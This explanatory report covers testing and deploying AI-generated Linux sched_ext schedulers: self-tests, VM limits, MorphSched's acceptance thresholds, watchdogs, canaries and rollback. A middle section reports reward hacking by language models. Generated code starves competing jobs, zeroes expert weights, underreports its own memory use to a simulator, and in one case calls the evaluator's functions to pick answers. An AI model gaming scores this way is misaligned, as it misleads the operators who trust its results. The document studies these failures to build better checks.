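The kernel's source code includes self-tests for sched_ext. They use small schedulers, some with deliberate mistakes, to test the kernel's side of the interface. For example, the scheduler in `enq_last_no_enq_fails` sets an option that tells the kernel to pass a CPU's only available task to `enqueue`, but it has no `enqueue` callback, so the kernel refuses to attach it. The verifier can't catch this mistake by analysing the callbacks one at a time, because the callback in question is missing.

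*Re* (Righi, 2026), a reply on the kernel's mailing list, discusses a more elaborate test that checks whether the kernel calls the `dequeue` callback at the right times, when a task leaves the scheduler's custody. Its seven scenarios place tasks in local, global and custom dispatch queues and in a map. The test records each task's state, so it can detect, for instance, a task that enters custody twice without leaving in between. It tracks only the tasks that happen to run during the test.

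The map in this test has room for 4,096 tasks. If it fills up, the test puts further tasks in one of sched_ext's built-in queues. Emil Tsalapatis, who reviewed the test, objected that the test would then pass even if storing a task had failed for some other reason. Righi replied that without this fallback, a full map would leave a task waiting, and the resulting stall would look like a kernel bug.

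Timing can also make a test unreliable. A summary of sched_ext changes from 2026 includes a fix for a self-test that sometimes failed because it relied on a fixed pause to coordinate several processes. The fix uses a pipe instead, which is a channel for passing data between processes. False failures like this are a particular problem for an agent that revises its code after every failed test, because it may change a scheduler that was already correct.

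### kGym and patches to the kernel's C code

AI agents also write patches for the kernel itself. The verifier doesn't analyse this code, and sched_ext can't remove it if it fails, so testing in a separate kernel is even more important. DAPLab built three connected tools for such patches:

- kBench is a collection of real kernel bugs. Each comes with the developers' fix and a script that reproduces the bug reliably.
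- kGym starts and tests thousands of kernel configurations in parallel, isolated from the rest of the system. It records what each kernel did and whether it crashed.
- kAgent is an agent that uses kGym to repair the bugs.

The agent first runs a script to reproduce a crash and collects the logs. A language model suggests where the fault might be, and the agent changes the code there. kGym then builds and starts the patched kernel and runs the script again. If the kernel still crashes, the agent uses the new logs to revise its explanation of the crash and tries another patch.

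A reliable script makes the result easier to interpret, because a crash that occurs in only one run out of ten could disappear by chance. The approach still tests mainly for the original crash. A patch could prevent the crash by disabling the feature that caused it, and other tests would be needed to detect the missing feature. MorphSched describes similar evasive repairs. DAPLab calls kGym's result a verified fix, meaning that the crash no longer occurs. This is weaker than Heimdall's proofs that two programs behave identically.

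### What a virtual machine hides

Some of a server's CPUs usually share a cache (a small, fast memory), and on large machines each group of CPUs has its own main memory, which it can reach faster than other groups' memory. A scheduler can run a task faster by keeping it close to its data, but a guest with two identical CPUs can't test this.

ktstr lets a test specify the layout. A single test can run on layouts with 4 to 252 virtual CPUs and 1 to 15 shared caches, but the tool skips layouts that are too large for the host. The guest's layout is also only a description. If the host runs two virtual CPUs on real cores that don't share a cache, the scheduler gains nothing from placing related tasks on them. ktstr normally ties virtual CPUs to particular real ones, although users can turn this off on shared machines.

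Timing in a guest is less reliable because two schedulers are involved. The guest's scheduler assigns tasks to virtual CPUs, and the host's scheduler decides when those virtual CPUs run. Suppose the guest's scheduler gives a task a 5-millisecond slice, but the host pauses the virtual CPU for 3 milliseconds of it. The task runs for only 2 milliseconds, and the scheduler under test appears slower than it is. The guest can measure this lost time, called steal time. A proposal at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) would also let the guest and host exchange scheduling information, with a sched_ext scheduler on the host setting the policy.

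Test workloads also differ from real traffic. A benchmark may send requests at a steady rate, while real users send them in bursts. On a real server, other programs compete for the same CPUs.

A run on real hardware removes the differences in layout and timing. ktstr can export a test as a script that runs the same workload without a virtual machine, under whichever scheduler is active. MorphSched reports measurements of its schedulers on both physical and virtual machines. But a run on real hardware lacks the guest's protection, so it makes sense only after the scheduler has run in a virtual machine without failing, and only on a server that nobody else depends on.

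### Faults that appear only at lower load

Dwivedi points out that tests at full load miss faults in how a scheduler uses idle CPUs, because no CPUs are idle then. Benchmarks that measure a machine's maximum throughput run at full load.

A scheduler might keep a separate queue for each of two CPUs and never move tasks between them. At full load, with ten tasks in each queue, both CPUs stay busy and throughput is at its maximum. When only two tasks are left, both in the first CPU's queue, they take turns on that CPU while the second sits idle, so each takes about twice as long as it should. Most servers spend much of their time below full load, so users could encounter this fault every day even though the benchmark result was perfect.

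The tests therefore have to cover several load levels. Dwivedi's list also includes different hardware and traffic patterns. With five load levels, four CPU layouts and six traffic patterns, there would be 120 combinations to test. If each run lasts 45 seconds, long enough for the watchdog to report a task that is stuck from the start, the full set takes 90 minutes. SchedCP needs about 2.5 minutes to produce a new version of a scheduler, so testing one version this thoroughly would take about 36 times as long as writing it. Testing on a second kernel version would double the testing time.

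Even 120 combinations can miss faults that need a very specific workload, such as the faults Goel and colleagues found in Linux's load balancer. Running many guests at once makes the tests finish sooner, but guests that compete for the host's CPUs disturb the timing that the tests measure.

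## Setting thresholds so that speed is not bought by starving other work

An agent that gets benchmark results after every test will keep revising its scheduler until its target metric is good enough. Suppose it has to reduce the response time of a database that shares its CPUs with a batch job. It could easily do this by running the batch job only when the database is idle, which on a busy machine may be almost never. The database's response times would be excellent, and the scheduler would pass the verifier.

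Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended work. According to *MorphSched*, a scheduler could do this by starving background tasks, delaying the system's own worker threads, or sending unrelated tasks down a low-priority path. MorphSched therefore measures the competing job as well as the program it is trying to speed up, and rejects a scheduler that slows the competing job too much.

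### Gamed scores in related work

AI-written code has scored well on performance in several similar tasks without doing the job properly. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a case resembling starvation. A language model had to write code that spreads the work of "experts", the specialised parts of a large AI model, evenly across processors. One candidate scored well on load balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must get at least one copy. In another task, the code had to reduce the cost of broadcasting data, and one candidate cut it by 90% by not sending some of the data.

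A score can also be wrong because the code being tested supplies one of the numbers used to calculate it. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Vulcan*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to write policies that decide which objects a cache should discard. Several policies, including the one with the best score, reported using 16 bytes of extra data per object but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported size, so it admitted more objects than the cache had room for, and the cache appeared to answer more requests than it could have. The underreporting may have been an ordinary mistake, but the search selected for it because it raised the score. After the researchers corrected the sizes, the best policy still beat a first-in, first-out cache by 1.2 to 13.66%.

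The problem persists with newer models. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that on a cloud scheduling task, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote code that looked for the evaluator's functions and used them to pick its answers.

MorphSched is less exposed to false reports. The language model writes the file that exports the scheduler's statistics, but the main results come from separate benchmark programs.

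### A target based on EEVDF's performance

MorphSched calls the program it wants to speed up the foreground workload, and the job that competes with it the interferer. Before the agent writes any code, the system runs both together under EEVDF and records how each performs. For services such as Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, the main measure is p99 latency. The target for a new scheduler is a fraction α of the EEVDF figure:

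L_target = α × L_EEVDF

If EEVDF gives a p99 latency of 10 milliseconds and α is 0.8, for example, the target is 8 milliseconds.

MorphSched uses a relative target because a fixed one, such as 5 milliseconds, may be impossible to meet on a slow machine or next to a demanding interferer. The agent would then keep rewriting code that had nothing wrong with it. A relative target avoids this as long as α is realistic, but meeting it doesn't mean the service is fast enough for its users. An operator who needs responses within 5 milliseconds would still have to check that separately.

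### Two violations and a combined score

MorphSched calculates two numbers for each scheduler it tests. The foreground violation is how far the p99 latency L exceeds the target, as a fraction of the target:

V_fg = max(0, (L − L_target) / L_target)

The background shortfall is how far the interferer's throughput B falls below a required minimum. This minimum is a share ρ of B₀, the interferer's throughput under EEVDF:

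V_be = max(0, (ρ × B₀ − B) / B₀)

MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if both numbers are zero. For foreground jobs that need throughput rather than quick responses, V_fg is the shortfall from a throughput target, also set relative to EEVDF.

Most early candidates fail at least one condition, and the agent needs to know which of them came closest. MorphSched ranks them by a combined score, in which lower is better:

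J = λ_fg × V_fg + λ_be × V_be − λ_prog × (F / F₀ + η × B / B₀)

F is the foreground workload's throughput and F₀ is its throughput under EEVDF. The first two terms penalise violations, and the last rewards a scheduler for the work that both programs complete. The λs and η are weights. The two penalty weights must be much larger than λ_prog, or a scheduler could offset the penalty for a violation by completing more foreground work.

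V_fg can't go below zero, so once a scheduler reaches the latency target, reducing latency further doesn't improve the first term. This removes one reason to take more CPU time from the interferer, although higher foreground throughput still improves the score slightly.

Other systems combine their measurements without such a minimum. *Beyond the Monolithic Scheduler* (2025) presents LAPS, which switches between ready-made schedulers. LAPS converts each measurement to a common scale and averages them, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. In the paper's audio-editing tests, some schedulers written by people improved individual measures to about 1.4 times the baseline, while their tail latency score dropped to 0.54 times the baseline. The average of these two figures is 0.97, which would suggest almost no change.

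### Redis next to a CPU-intensive job

MorphSched's main example is Redis running beside stress-ng, a program that keeps CPUs busy with artificial work. Under EEVDF, Redis had a p99 latency of 14.087 milliseconds, and stress-ng completed 40,743 operations per second. The plan for a Redis scheduler of this kind required the interfering program to keep at least 85% of its EEVDF throughput, so ρ is 0.85 and the minimum for stress-ng is 34,632 operations per second.

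The scheduler that the agent wrote sorts tasks into three classes:

- Redis tasks get a limited bonus when they wake up, so they tend to run sooner.
- stress-ng tasks get a limited penalty, but only if Redis has been active recently.
- All other tasks go through a shared path that is designed not to starve them.

With this scheduler, p99 latency fell by 22.8% to 10.879 milliseconds. Average latency fell from 1.460 to 1.256 milliseconds, and Redis's throughput rose slightly, from 1.58 to 1.59 million requests per second. stress-ng kept 89.2% of its throughput, or about 36,343 operations per second. Its shortfall is therefore:

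V_be = max(0, 0.85 − 0.892) = 0

Now suppose another candidate reduced p99 latency to 7 milliseconds and let Redis handle 2.21 million requests per second, but left stress-ng with only 70% of its throughput. Its shortfall would be:

V_be = max(0, 0.85 − 0.70) = 0.15

MorphSched would reject this candidate however fast Redis had become.

The paper doesn't give values for α or the weights, so the next table uses assumed values of 0.8 for α and 1 for both λ_prog and η. It compares the three schedulers' scores when both penalty weights are 1 and when both are 100.

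| Scheduler | Redis p99 | stress-ng throughput kept | V_fg | V_be | J, penalty weights of 1 | J, penalty weights of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEVDF | 14.087 ms | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | −1.75 | 23.00 |
| Generated scheduler | 10.879 ms | 89.2% | 0 | 0 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| Assumed candidate | 7 ms | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | −1.95 | 12.90 |

With penalty weights of 1, the assumed candidate has the best score, because Redis's extra throughput outweighs the harm to stress-ng. With weights of 100, the generated scheduler has the best score by a wide margin. The weights can't make MorphSched accept the assumed candidate, but they affect which versions the agent builds on.

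The 85% minimum also allows a scheduler to take up to 15% of the interferer's throughput without any penalty in V_be, and the generated scheduler took 10.8%. The operator has to decide whether a 22.8% reduction in latency justifies that loss, based on how much the competing job matters.

The scheduler also recognises both programs by name. A real batch job with a different name would fall into the third class and escape the penalty. The 22.8% improvement therefore applies to this pair of programs, and Redis might gain less when it runs alongside others.

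### Results in 120 configurations

The MorphSched paper tested four foreground workloads on five machines. Redis, the web server Nginx and Memcached had latency targets, and Sysbench, a CPU benchmark, had a throughput target. Each workload ran alone and beside each of five interferers, which stressed the CPU, the cache or the memory, compressed files, or compiled the Linux kernel. The agent wrote a scheduler for each of the 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 configurations, and nobody edited the code by hand.

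Each result is the mean of three runs. Before every run, the system removed the active scheduler, restarted the programs and reloaded the new scheduler. The foreground measure improved in all 120 configurations, by 26.5% on average and up to 87.3%.

| Machine | Mean improvement over EEVDF |
|---|---|
| Physical, Intel i9-14900 | 40.6% |
| Virtual, 4 CPUs | 22.8% |
| Virtual, 6 CPUs | 18.5% |
| Virtual, 10 CPUs | 20.7% |
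| Virtual, 16 CPUs | 29.7% |

The virtual machines may have gained less for reasons other than virtualization, since they ran on an older type of processor and the designers did not control the host. Redis improved most among the workloads, by 32.2% on average, and Sysbench improved least, by 16.3%.

These figures are good evidence that an agent can beat EEVDF on a measure it is given in advance, but weaker evidence about workloads that change, because each scheduler was developed and finally measured on the same pair of programs. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends separate validation tests for this reason. In its experiments, a cloud scheduling policy developed on only one pattern of machine availability did worse on other patterns.

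The designers also compared MorphSched with five human-written sched_ext schedulers. When Redis ran beside a CPU-intensive job, MorphSched reduced p99 latency from 10.06 to 6.40 milliseconds, but two of the five did better. With a memory-intensive job, MorphSched had the lowest latency. In the three Sysbench tests, it had the highest throughput, and the five others were slower than EEVDF. This comparison covers only foreground performance, so it doesn't show which scheduler treated the competing job best.

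### When p99 improves and the average gets worse

The p99 latency can improve without most requests getting faster. The paper gives average latencies for the three services in 90 configurations, and in nine the average was worse than under EEVDF. The largest increase was 8.7%, for Redis beside a memory-intensive job on the virtual machine with 10 CPUs.

As a simplified example, suppose that under EEVDF, 980 of 1,000 requests take 1 millisecond and the other 20 take 15. The p99 latency is 15 milliseconds and the average is 1.28. A new scheduler cuts the 20 slow requests to 10 milliseconds but slows the rest to 1.2. The p99 latency falls by a third, but the average rises to about 1.38 milliseconds and 98% of requests take longer.

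MorphSched's acceptance rule does not include average latency, so it would not reject such a scheduler. Most of the increases were small, and some could be measurement noise, since the paper reports only means.

### How often the agent met its targets

In MorphSched's selected cases, 24 of the 69 rounds of writing and testing produced an accepted scheduler. Of the 57 schedulers that ran, more than half missed their targets.

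If no run in a case produced an accepted scheduler, the designers used the scheduler with the lowest score J. Such a scheduler still violates at least one of the two conditions, possibly by harming the interferer. The paper doesn't report how many of these fallback runs there were or whether any contributed to the 120 results. An improvement over EEVDF in every configuration therefore doesn't show that every configuration had an accepted scheduler.

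### Where the system measured the competing job

The minimum for the background job works only if the system can measure that job's progress. According to the notes in *MorphSched*'s code repository, the published software can do this automatically only for CPU stress. For the other interferers, it saves the raw logs, but the code to extract a progress figure from them is unfinished. The notes therefore do not claim that a scheduler has met both conditions in those cases.

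CPU stress accounts for 20 of the 120 configurations. In another 20, the foreground workload ran alone, so there was no competing job to protect. If the evaluation used the same software as the repository, the remaining 80 had no automatic check on the competing job, and some of their gains could have come from slowing that job down.

For the CPU-stress tests, the paper gives one background figure per foreground workload:

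| Foreground workload | stress-ng throughput compared with EEVDF |
|---|---|
| Redis | 98.1% |
| Nginx | 89.9% |
| Memcached | 116.3% |
| Sysbench | 100.9% |

All four figures are above 85%. Beside Memcached and Sysbench, stress-ng did more work than under EEVDF, slightly more in one case and considerably more in the other. The gains in these tests therefore did not depend on starving stress-ng as a whole. But a single figure per workload can hide differences between tests. The Redis figure is 98.1%, while stress-ng kept only 89.2% in the detailed example.

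The unit of measurement is also crude. stress-ng counts "bogo ops", which are repetitions of its artificial tasks and, according to the Arch Linux manual page *stress-ng*, "not a reliable metric of performance or throughput". MorphSched compares results from the same stress test on the same machine, which is more reasonable than comparing across tests or machines. Still, a difference of a few percentage points near the 85% minimum is not a firm basis for accepting or rejecting a scheduler.

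### One starved thread inside a good total

Even an exact total would not show how the work was divided. Suppose stress-ng starts eight equal processes and a new scheduler never runs one of them. If the other seven work as fast as before, the total is 87.5% of the EEVDF figure, above the 85% minimum. If the seven also use the CPU time the eighth should have had, the total could stay close to 100%, and V_be is zero in both cases.

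In a long enough test, the stall watchdog would catch the process that never runs, but not one that gets a tiny amount of CPU time every few seconds. The rule that fixed the problem with the AI model's experts was stricter here because it set a minimum for each expert instead of one minimum for all of them together.

MorphSched generates code from a plan that calls for protection against starvation. For Redis, the plan includes a setting called `starvation_guard`, and the resulting scheduler limits its bonuses and penalties. But this setting is an instruction to the model, and the acceptance rule doesn't test whether every task gets its turn. The designers also measured how long tasks waited for a CPU after becoming ready, but used this only to explain the results. When Redis ran beside CPU-intensive and memory-intensive jobs, the average wait increased even though p99 latency fell.

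A starved task may also belong to neither Redis nor stress-ng. The example error message in Heo's watchdog proposal named `dbus-daemon`, a service that passes messages between programs, which had waited 6.478 seconds to run. *Add a deadline server for sched_ext tasks* (Righi, 2026) shows a similar report in which a kernel worker thread waited 5.043 seconds. A real-time task caused that stall, not the scheduler, but the trace shows that a single thread can stall while other work continues. Both benchmarks might meet their targets during such a stall because neither measures the work of these threads.

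### The limits that MorphSched's designers state

The MorphSched paper tests one foreground workload with at most one competing job. It notes that real servers may run several important services at once, each with its own performance target, some of which may conflict. The published formulas don't cover this situation because they have one foreground term and one background term.

The quality of the generated code also depends on the language model and the kernel version. The designers repeated six of the tests with GPT-5.5, Qwen-3.7-max and Gemini-3.1-pro. All three produced schedulers that beat EEVDF in all six, but no model was best in every test. Changes to the sched_ext interface are a separate risk, because the agent relies on a stored description of the kernel functions it may call, which can become outdated.

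The designers consider their checks sufficient for exploring schedulers automatically on a real kernel, but say they are "not a formal correctness proof". They call for stronger static analysis, longer stress tests and deployment-specific safeguards before anyone uses a generated scheduler in production.

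## Releasing the scheduler on a live system and taking it back

A scheduler that has passed every test can still fail on a live machine with hardware or traffic that the tests did not include. If it does, sched_ext removes it and returns the machine to EEVDF without a reboot. This protects the kernel, but services may already have missed their deadlines, so operators also release new code in stages and watch how it performs.

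### From the error to the default scheduler

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a running scheduler stops when the kernel detects an internal error such as a stalled task, when the scheduler's user-space program ends, or when an operator presses SysRq-S. The kernel handles the SysRq key directly, so the operator doesn't need to type a command in a terminal, which is itself a task that the scheduler may be starving.

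The source file by Heo and Vernet shows what happens after an error:

1. The kernel stores the error message and a list of the functions that were running. If several CPUs report errors at once, only the first report counts.
2. It writes the debug dump before it moves any tasks, so the dump shows them where the scheduler left them.
3. It wakes a helper thread, which it created when it loaded the scheduler. The helper has real-time priority, so it runs ahead of all the tasks that the faulty scheduler was handling.
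4. The kernel enters bypass mode, in which it ignores the scheduler's decisions and runs the tasks by simple built-in rules.
5. It moves all the tasks back to EEVDF. For this purpose it keeps a list of every task from creation until the task's memory is free again, which includes tasks that are in the middle of exiting.

The kernel writes the dump only for errors, so an operator who wants to remove a slow scheduler with SysRq-S should first request a dump with SysRq-D.

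Bypass mode has two settings, which an administrator can change while the machine is running:

| Setting | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Time slice for every task (`slice_bypass_us`) | 5 ms | 0.1 to 100 ms |
| Time between attempts to even out the load (`bypass_lb_intv_us`) | 500 ms | 0 to 10 s (0 turns this off) |

The documentation describes both settings as debugging aids that normally need no adjustment. The defaults keep tasks running but don't suit services that need quick responses. If a CPU has 40 runnable tasks when bypass mode begins and each uses its whole slice, a task that has just run waits 195 milliseconds for its next turn. Up to half a second can pass before the kernel moves some of the tasks to less busy CPUs.

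Bypass mode has needed fixing. A scheduler can put many tasks into one shared queue, even if some may run only on certain CPUs. Each CPU then searches through tasks it can't run, and on a large machine this search could lock up the system. Since Linux 6.19, bypass mode has used a separate queue for each CPU. The kernel also tries to remove the scheduler when it detects an unresponsive CPU. Developers can test this recovery with the example scheduler `scx_cpu0`, which queues all tasks together and runs them only on the first CPU.

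### A working kernel and a machine that does nothing useful

In slides from May 2026, Dwivedi distinguishes between whether the kernel stays available and whether the whole system makes progress. For example, a network filter that drops all traffic can be memory-safe and finish quickly on every packet, so the verifier accepts it and the kernel keeps running. But no request reaches the machine, so it is as useless to its users as if it had crashed.

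Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2026), in *CCAaaS*, make the same point from experience at Meta, where eBPF programs control how fast servers send data to one another. They write that the verifier keeps a program from crashing the kernel, but "this is not safety". They call for research on verifying what programs do, especially what a set of programs does together. A sched_ext scheduler is such a set, and starvation often comes from how its callbacks interact.

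The stall watchdog limits how long a scheduler can starve a task, but the limit is too long for some services. With the default timeout, it reports a stalled task after 30 to 45 seconds. Suppose a database server has to send a signal to its cluster every second, and the cluster replaces any server that hasn't sent one for 10 seconds. If a faulty scheduler starves the task that sends the signal, the cluster will replace the server long before the watchdog acts. The kernel will still return to EEVDF as designed, but only after the service has had an outage.

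The removal can also go unnoticed, since the machine keeps running under EEVDF. The kernel increments a counter, `enable_seq`, each time it enables a BPF scheduler. If the counter is above zero and no BPF scheduler is active, one was enabled earlier and has since been removed or stopped.

### Starvation in production

The slides also report one or two cases of starvation a month in production. Some appeared only on particular hardware, and others only when a new workload arrived.

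This is direct evidence that tested schedulers still starve tasks in real use. A monthly count doesn't give the risk for a single machine, which also depends on how many machines were running these schedulers. But the circumstances show what tests before the release can miss. A micro-VM test can't reveal a fault that needs hardware the test machine doesn't have, and no test can include a workload that doesn't exist yet. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the release is complete.

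### Reserved CPU time for sched_ext tasks

Some stalls come from real-time tasks, which Linux runs ahead of sched_ext tasks. These stalls are fairly common on desktop systems, where audio services and the program that draws the screen often run as real-time tasks. In the 5-second stall of a kernel worker thread mentioned earlier, the real-time task was Sway, which draws the screen. Users often blame the scheduler for such stalls, but it has no control over real-time tasks.

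Linux already had a remedy for tasks under its default scheduler. Phoronix's *Linux 6.12 Scheduler Code Adds SCHED_DEADLINE Servers & Complete EEVDF* reports that Linux gained deadline servers, which reserve some CPU time for low-priority tasks. A deadline server belongs to a scheduling class above real-time tasks and uses its reserved time to run tasks from a lower class. In version 6.12, which also introduced sched_ext, the servers ran only the default scheduler's tasks, so sched_ext tasks lacked this protection from the start.

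The "ext server" by Andrea Righi and Joel Fernandes is a deadline server for sched_ext tasks. Each CPU has one, and it starts when the first sched_ext task joins that CPU's queue. Righi explains that the kernel keeps the server's reservation of CPU time even when no sched_ext scheduler is loaded, because creating and removing it each time would be more complicated. Administrators can change the size of the reservation.

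A self-test runs a sched_ext task against a real-time task that never pauses. In the published output, the real-time task ran for 4.75 seconds and the sched_ext task for 0.25. The test passes if the sched_ext task gets more than 4% of the time, and here it got 5%. That is enough to prevent a stall, but a job that needs 1 second of CPU time would take about 20 seconds at this rate. The loaded scheduler still chooses which sched_ext task runs, so the server can't help a task that the scheduler passes over.

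Linux 7.0 added the ext server (Molnar, 2026, *Merge tag 'sched-core-2026-02-09'*). On older kernels without it, the watchdog can remove a correct scheduler because of a real-time task. An agent that received only the message about the stalled task might then rewrite correct code. The debug dump helps because it also gives the class of the task running on each CPU.

### When the enabling step starves

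A machine can also hang while it is switching to a new scheduler. To enable one, a thread moves tasks one by one from the default class to the sched_ext class. The thread is an ordinary task, so at some point it moves itself. Tasks still in the default class then take precedence over it, because the default class ranks above the sched_ext class. If those tasks keep the CPUs busy, the thread never runs again, and the system hangs with the switch half finished.

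Heo fixed this in March 2026 by moving the work to a dedicated kernel thread with real-time priority, so tasks in either class can no longer starve it. The program that requested the switch waits until this thread has finished. The fault came from an earlier change that made the kernel enter bypass mode while enabling a scheduler. Bypass mode replaced a method that kept other tasks from interrupting the thread enabling the scheduler, although that method had not covered every case either.

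The fix has reached the main kernel, as Heo's commit in a copy of Linus Torvalds's source tree shows. Heo also marked it for the maintained older versions from 6.12 onwards. Teams that use an older kernel need to check that their version includes it. A test in a lightly loaded micro-VM would probably not reveal the hang, which occurs only when there are enough ordinary tasks to keep the CPUs busy. That is much more likely on a live server.

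### Faults in the recovery code

Removing a scheduler can also deadlock. In May 2026, Heo described a short period during removal in which the kernel assigns new tasks to the default class while the CPUs still skip that class. These tasks can't run until the removal finishes. If another part of the kernel is waiting for one of these tasks while holding a lock that the removal needs, neither can continue. This can happen only on kernels that allow several sched_ext schedulers at once.

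Heo (2026) describes a more serious fault that a user had reported as hard hangs. It involved core scheduling, an optional feature that chooses tasks for all the hardware threads of a processor core together. Since version 6.19, sched_ext could release a lock partway through this choice, which allowed two choices to overwrite each other. One kind of test load brought the kernel down within seconds. Heo's fix dates from August 2026.

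According to the kernel documentation, the system stays intact whatever the scheduler does. These cases show that this guarantee depends on sched_ext's own code, which changes often. Gupta and colleagues had similar problems with their network programs, which triggered hidden kernel bugs and disrupted production traffic even though the verifier had accepted them. The bugs included faulty recursion and incorrect reference counts, and many appeared unpredictably and with varying symptoms. Removing the program can't help once the kernel has crashed, so the number of machines running it at that moment matters.

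### Removing the right scheduler

When several schedulers share a machine, the kernel also has to decide which one to remove. Heo's log describes a "rescue" queue on each CPU, which serves waiting tasks with a limited share of that CPU's time. If one scheduler's tasks flood the queue, another scheduler's task may wait in it until the watchdog reports a stall. The watchdog attributes the stall to the scheduler that owns the waiting task, although the other scheduler's tasks caused the delay.

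A rule from August 2026, written for Linux 7.3, is based on consumption instead. The kernel keeps a running average of how much rescue time each scheduler has recently used on each CPU. When the oldest task in the queue has waited too long (4 seconds by default), the kernel removes the scheduler with the highest average. For example, if scheduler A fills the queue with 50 tasks and scheduler B has one task waiting behind them, the kernel removes A after about 4 seconds, whereas the watchdog alone would have removed B after at least 30 seconds.

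### Releasing in stages

The watchdog acts on one machine after a task has stalled. A canary deployment limits how many machines a fault can reach and can reveal problems that never stall a task. For example, if a new scheduler raises p99 latency from 10 to 14 milliseconds, the watchdog would not trigger, but comparing the canary machines with machines still running the old scheduler would show the difference.

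SchedCP's design ends with a canary deployment of this kind, but Zheng and colleagues don't report results from one. Gupta and colleagues give the most detailed published account of releasing similar eBPF code. Meta has run their system for more than five years, and it now manages over 97% of the traffic between the company's servers. Its eBPF programs implement congestion control, which slows a connection down when the network is overloaded. Each algorithm is a set of callbacks that the kernel replaces as a unit, through the same eBPF mechanism that sched_ext uses.

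The releases run on NetEdit, Meta's tool for managing eBPF programs. It can handle millions of servers, according to APNIC's *Building NetEdit* (2025). One reason for building it, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, was fast A/B testing, in which two groups run different versions and engineers compare the results.

Meta's engineers first released a new algorithm for traffic between regions to a subset of connections. This kept the risk small, but their network measurements combined connections using the old and new algorithms, so they couldn't tell which one had caused a change in lost packets. They then switched to releasing the new algorithm for one pair of regions at a time, so that all traffic between those two regions used the same version. During the release, they also checked that more than 90% of active connections used the new algorithm and had not fallen back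 to the kernel's default.

A sched_ext scheduler normally handles all ordinary tasks on a machine, so measurements from one machine reflect a single scheduler. But if a service spreads each request over many machines and only some of them run the new scheduler, the total response time reflects both the old scheduler and the new one.

Deploying an algorithm in stages can take as long as developing it. Meta took 9 months to develop its current algorithm for traffic within regions and 10 months to deploy it. For traffic between regions, development and deployment took 6 months each. SchedCP's agent takes about 2.5 minutes to produce a new version of a scheduler, so a team that released each version as carefully as Meta did could put only a tiny fraction of them into production.

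### What a rollback can leave behind

A rollback, or return to the old version, generally takes Meta about three minutes. NetEdit loads a trusted algorithm, applies it to all existing connections, and then removes the faulty one. When the engineers withdrew the new algorithm for traffic between regions, they reverted five regions one after another, because a sudden change everywhere could have caused side effects. Each region took 5 to 10 minutes, and the whole rollback took less than a day.

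Some rollbacks caused new problems:

- The new algorithm had turned on a feature by which switches mark packets to signal congestion. Both ends agree on this when a connection opens, and it stays on after the algorithm changes. Linux's default algorithm, Cubic, treats every mark as a lost packet, so it isn't a safe replacement on such connections. The engineers wrote a modified version that handles the marks correctly and now use it as the trusted fallback.
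- In another rollback, an older program wrote data into a shared map in a format that the current algorithm misread. The kernel had accepted the map because it checks only the size of the entries. About 25% of the traffic behaved incorrectly and performance suffered. Meta now gives all its maps version numbers.
- Ending the user-space program did not remove the algorithm from the kernel, and the restarted program then couldn't load a new one. This affected about 4,000 servers a week, until the engineers tied each algorithm to an owner whose exit removes it. After that, the number fell below ten.

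sched_ext avoids the third problem, since a scheduler stops when its user-space program ends. The return to EEVDF also avoids the second, because EEVDF doesn't read the scheduler's maps. But SchedCP's circuit breaker restores the last scheduler known to work, which may be another set of eBPF programs. If the two versions share a map, the older one could misread what the newer one has written. EEVDF is therefore the simpler fallback, although the machine loses whatever the older scheduler had gained. Neither choice clears a backlog of requests that has already built up.

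### Thresholds for automatic reversal

The published mechanisms differ in what triggers them and in what runs afterwards:

| Mechanism | Trigger | What runs afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall watchdog | A task has waited longer than the timeout | EEVDF | 30 to 45 s to detect, by default |
| SysRq-S | An operator presses the keys | EEVDF | not stated |
| Rule for the rescue queue | The oldest task has waited too long | The remaining schedulers | 4 s to detect, by default |
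| SchedCP's circuit breaker | Performance drops during the canary | The last scheduler known to work | not stated |
| Meta's rollback | A new version turns out to be faulty | A trusted algorithm | about 3 minutes to carry out |

The two mechanisms that respond to a waiting task have exact limits, but those that respond to poor performance don't. Gupta and colleagues describe how they roll back and how long it takes, but not the level of packet loss or latency that triggers a rollback. Zheng and colleagues don't give a threshold for SchedCP's circuit breaker either. MorphSched's rule that a competing job must keep 85% of its throughput applies to tests before the release.

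The circuit breaker's threshold is hard to choose on a live system because performance varies even when nobody changes the code. If the breaker reacted to a 2% drop in performance, ordinary changes in traffic could trigger it every day. If it reacted only to a 30% drop, a scheduler could make every request 20% slower and stay in place.

The size of the canary group also matters. If the one or two starvation cases a month that Dwivedi reports came from a single fleet and were spread evenly over its machines, a canary group with 1% of those machines would have one case every four to eight years. A short canary deployment can catch a fault that affects most machines, but it would almost certainly miss one this rare, and the watchdog would have to handle it after the full release.
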